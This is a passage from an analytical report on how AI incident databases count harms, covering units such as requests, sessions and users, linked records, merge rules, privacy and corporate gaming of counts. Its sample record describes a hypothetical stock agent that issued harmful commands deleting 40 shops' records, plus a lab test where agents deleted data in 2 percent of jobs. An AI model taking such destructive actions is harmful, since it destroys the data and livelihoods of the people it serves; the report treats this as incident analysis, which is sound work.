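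The direction of the change is more convincing. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations about suicide found 52 percent fewer bad ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. This is a much smaller improvement than the 87 percent fall from 60 to 8 percent. If the share of bad responses had fallen by only 52 percent in August, to 29 percent, and stayed there, the total would still have risen, to about 5.1 million harmful conversations in 2025, and the rate would still have fallen, to 0.71 of its earlier level.

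Counting conversations instead of responses could shrink the measured improvement further. If each response has an independent 8 percent chance of being bad, a conversation with ten responses has a 57 percent chance of containing at least one bad response. At 60 percent per response, practically every such conversation would contain one. Lowering the rate from 60 to 8 percent would therefore reduce bad responses by 87 percent, but conversations containing one by only 43 percent.

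Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation to show how uncertain their classification was. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent. The decimals are misleading because the simulation used rough guesses about the errors, such as a factor of two either way for harm. It also treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. Errors in the assumed share of bad responses would affect the rate even though errors in the number of users would cancel out.

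### Records that keep several units

If no single unit is right for every question, a record could hold counts in several units and let readers choose.

Such a record needs identifiers that link its parts. In the reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, the authority that receives a first report gives it an identifier, which later reports about the same incident cite. The template has separate fields for the number of users and non-users affected, and reporters mark each number as known, estimated or unknown. The field for non-users matters because Richards and colleagues found that AI had harmed users in 35 percent of incidents and members of the public going about ordinary civic life in 39 percent, with some overlap.

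The AI Incident Database needs a clearer link between its records of campaigns and the smaller records within them. Atherton and McGregor have editors connect these as "related incidents", a label that also covers events that merely share an actor or a cause. A more specific label, such as "part of", would let software exclude the smaller records from totals. When editors merge two duplicate records, the database redirects the old number to the surviving record, so existing references still work.

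A record can also describe both harm to an individual and wider harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of incidents involving children, includes a case near Baltimore in which a school weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers labelled the harm to the student as a loss of rights and freedoms, and the wider harm as an erosion of due process. For 110 of their 1,331 incidents, they could identify a wider harm but not a type of harm to an individual. A database that required an individual victim could have excluded these cases.

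Each record could include a range for the number of harms it describes, as in the self-harm study, but this is risky. Mengesha and colleagues also looked at investment scams that used deepfakes, and found 13 records for 2024 and 21 for 2025, about 1.6 times as many. The estimated number of victims went from between 13 and 1,101 to between 23 and 970,166, so the upper limit rose almost 900-fold. Over the same period, complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose by a factor of about 1.5. The growth in records was much closer to the growth in complaints than the growth in the upper limit was, though this may be a coincidence.

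The ranges would be more useful if editors labelled each record as an individual case, a test or a claim about a population. Analysts could then total the individual cases without one company's statistics dominating the count.

Databases should also publish their merge decisions, as the Agent Incident Registry does. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to add a note explaining unusual boundaries between incidents. If editors recorded these decisions in a standard form, researchers could split the merged records and check whether a trend depended on the merge rule.

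Aggregate evidence should be recorded separately from incidents. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports are unsuitable for harms that are very common, or too private or diffuse for people to report, and that surveys and company data are needed instead. The AI Incident Database's "issues" could hold this evidence if each entry included the four parts of the question format. In Case D, for example, the entry could state that among 5,000 applicants from one group, a hiring tool refused 300 more than it would have under equal treatment. Researchers could find the entry alongside the incidents, and the 300 refusals would not be counted as events.

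### A sample record

The stock agent that deleted the records of 40 shops could have a record like this one. The more detailed figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | First deletion 1 March, last deletion 7 March, first article 2 March | Known |
| System | Stock agent, version 4.1, and the exact version of its underlying model | Known |
| Requests | 46 harmful commands out of 620,000 requests | Known |
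| Sessions | 43 harmful runs out of 31,000 | Known |
| Users | 40 shops out of 2,600 | Known |
| Other affected people | 150 to 900 customers | Estimated |
| Financial loss | No figure yet | Unknown |
| Sources | Three news articles, one lawsuit and the company's logs | Known |
| Merge decision | One incident, because the same version failed in the same way within a week | Published with reasons |
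| Linked record | A pharmacy that couldn't fill prescriptions, marked as part of this incident | Left out of totals |
| Aggregate evidence | A laboratory test in which similar agents deleted data in 2 percent of jobs | Left out of totals |

A reader can count the failure as one incident, 40 affected shops or 46 commands. It affected 1.5 percent of the shops but 0.14 percent of the runs. The laboratory rate is about 14 times the rate in actual use, which is a good reason to keep the two rates separate. The difference might mean the test was unusually hard or the company had missed some deletions.

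An editor with only the news articles could fill in the 40 shops, but not the numbers of requests and sessions or the totals needed to calculate rates. A better format makes these gaps visible, but it can't replace information that the company hasn't disclosed.

### Privacy, workload and gaming

Detailed records raise the same privacy problem as linked logs, but the company or a regulator could keep the identifiers of the 40 shops and publish only the totals. Even totals can sometimes identify people, such as the customers of the only pharmacy in a village, so editors may have to publish a range or leave out the location.

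Linking incidents across companies is also difficult. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to attribute problems or outputs further down the supply chain. The others may have unpublished internal methods.

Adding the new fields to existing records would take the AI Incident Database substantial but manageable work. If each record took 20 minutes, its 1,460 incidents would require about 490 hours, or three months of full-time work. Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to research the systems involved in old incidents whenever they update a record. Exempting old incidents from the new fields in a similar way would save time, but analysts could then follow trends only from the date of the change.

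Sidhu and colleagues recommend that a first report require only information the reporter can reasonably provide. A company may need weeks to establish how many people were harmed, so that number often belongs in a later report. Requiring it within two days would delay reports or lead companies to guess.

Recording each incident in several units makes some kinds of misleading reporting harder. If a company had to report both failed requests and affected customers, it could not report that 0.007 percent of requests failed and leave out that 1.5 percent of its customers lost data. But it could still mark unfavorable numbers as unknown, so a regulator would need to ask for an explanation of any number still unknown in the final report.

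A company could also change its detector. OpenAI says its estimates of users in distress may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and later measurements may not be comparable. Improving a measurement is legitimate, but a record should name the detector version so that nobody mistakes the change for a trend. Regulators should also be careful about punishing companies for high counts, because that could encourage companies to stop looking for cases, which is the easiest way to lower a count.

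False precision may be the hardest problem to avoid, because a number in a database tends to look more reliable than the guess behind it. The limit that Mengesha and colleagues set for expert estimates would help if databases also applied it to harm counts. The range of 23 to 970,166 scam victims would far exceed that limit. The range of 10,014 to 110,025 harms in the self-harm study would fall within it, because the top is only 11 times the bottom, even though nearly all of it comes from two records. A database should therefore also show each total without its largest records.
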